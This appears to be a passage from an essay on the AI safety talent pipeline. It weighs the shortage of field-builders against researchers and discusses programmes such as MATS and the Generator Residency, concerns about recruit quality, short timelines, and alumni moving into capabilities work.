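Kidd makes a similar case in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025). He thinks the field gives researchers more status than founders and field-builders, and often better pay, which discourages people who would be good at building organisations. Applications to mentor at MATS were growing by 50% a year, while the number of working researchers was growing by only 25%. He concludes that a shortage of training programmes and founders was the main constraint on growth.

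Bergal and Kidd both have a stake in the answer. Bergal's team funds many of the programmes in her survey, including MATS, and Kidd acknowledges a conflict of interest. But they see more applications and job searches than almost anyone else, and some researchers agree with them. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, told Bergal that the field does too little field-building and that researchers should spend more of their own time on it. If they did, field-building would increase without changing the number of field-builders.

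In *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for researchers* (2025), Clay counted more than 20 full-time fellowships, and only three were for people who didn't want to do research. He thinks this teaches newcomers that research is the only way in, and leads organisations to fill management and policy jobs with people who were selected as researchers. But the field's leaders disagreed about which other roles it needed most, and the ones he discusses include advocates and policy experts as well as field-builders, so his evidence for a shortage of non-researchers is only partly evidence for a shortage of field-builders.

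Some readers defended the preference for researchers. One who had done a lot of hiring said he could teach a technical person to manage people, but couldn't teach a manager enough technical knowledge to set good priorities. Programmes have nevertheless begun to change. Kairos and Constellation brought 27 people to Berkeley for the first Generator Residency, a programme for generalists. According to *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*, some residents ran workshops or supported university groups. MATS (2026) added a track for founders and field-builders that autumn.

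Kairos and Constellation report that research vacancies often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies may attract between none and five. This suggests that good field-builders are scarce. But many field-builders train junior researchers, and training more of them adds little if research jobs already have dozens of qualified applicants. The shortage is a better argument for hiring people who can find experienced mentors, manage projects or start new organisations than for expanding introductory courses.

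Kidd's critics also questioned the quality of the programmes' recruits. One thought the typical MATS participant had got worse over several cohorts, and that many could no longer explain why AI might be an existential risk. Kidd disagreed, citing better mentor ratings and an acceptance rate that had fallen from 33% in 2022 to 4.3% in 2025. The critic replied that a low acceptance rate shows only that many people want to get in, including some who have learned what selectors look for. Another commenter thought recruits tend to drift to easier problems that don't matter. If so, a field could have nine researchers for every field-builder and still make little progress.

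### Short timelines and work on capabilities

When Bergal's article appeared on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that new recruits might not have time to become useful. He expected AI to outperform top human experts by about 2028, and guessed that half the people who started in the next year would never catch up with AI systems at research, so he would already put less effort into introductory programmes. Others answered that people can start contributing within a year, and that the objection applies less to policy and communication.

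The model gives some support to both sides. In the example with limited time but no shortage of recruits, a higher p meant fewer researchers for the first two years and more from the third. The delay would be shorter if recruits became productive quickly. Kairos used to estimate that its most promising participants needed one to three years to have an impact, but now estimates five to nine months. That estimate covers only roughly the top 10% of participants at SPAR and the top 30% at Pathfinder, so the average participant probably takes longer.

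Other readers worried more that recruits would end up in capabilities work, which makes AI more powerful. Published figures suggest that a minority do. Clay estimated that about 30 of his 647 alumni, or 4.5%, worked at leading AI companies outside their safety teams. A commenter from MATS said its alumni held eight safety jobs for every capabilities job.

Whether that is acceptable depends on how one weighs the two kinds of work. One commenter imagined 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers. If a programme added 500 people to each group, the number of capabilities researchers per safety researcher would fall from ten to seven. He thought this would be a clear improvement, even though half the programme's graduates had gone into capabilities work. His view assumes that the proportion matters more than the speed of progress, and that safety research doesn't itself help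 companies build stronger systems. Another reader disputed the second assumption.

The broadest objection was that early efforts to recruit people to work on AI risk had helped bring about DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and so might have done more harm than good. Defenders replied that anyone who blames field-building for the companies should also credit it with the people who have spent years warning about the risks and working on them. A headcount of researchers can't settle this dispute, because it leaves out trainees who take capabilities jobs just as it leaves out those who take unrelated jobs.
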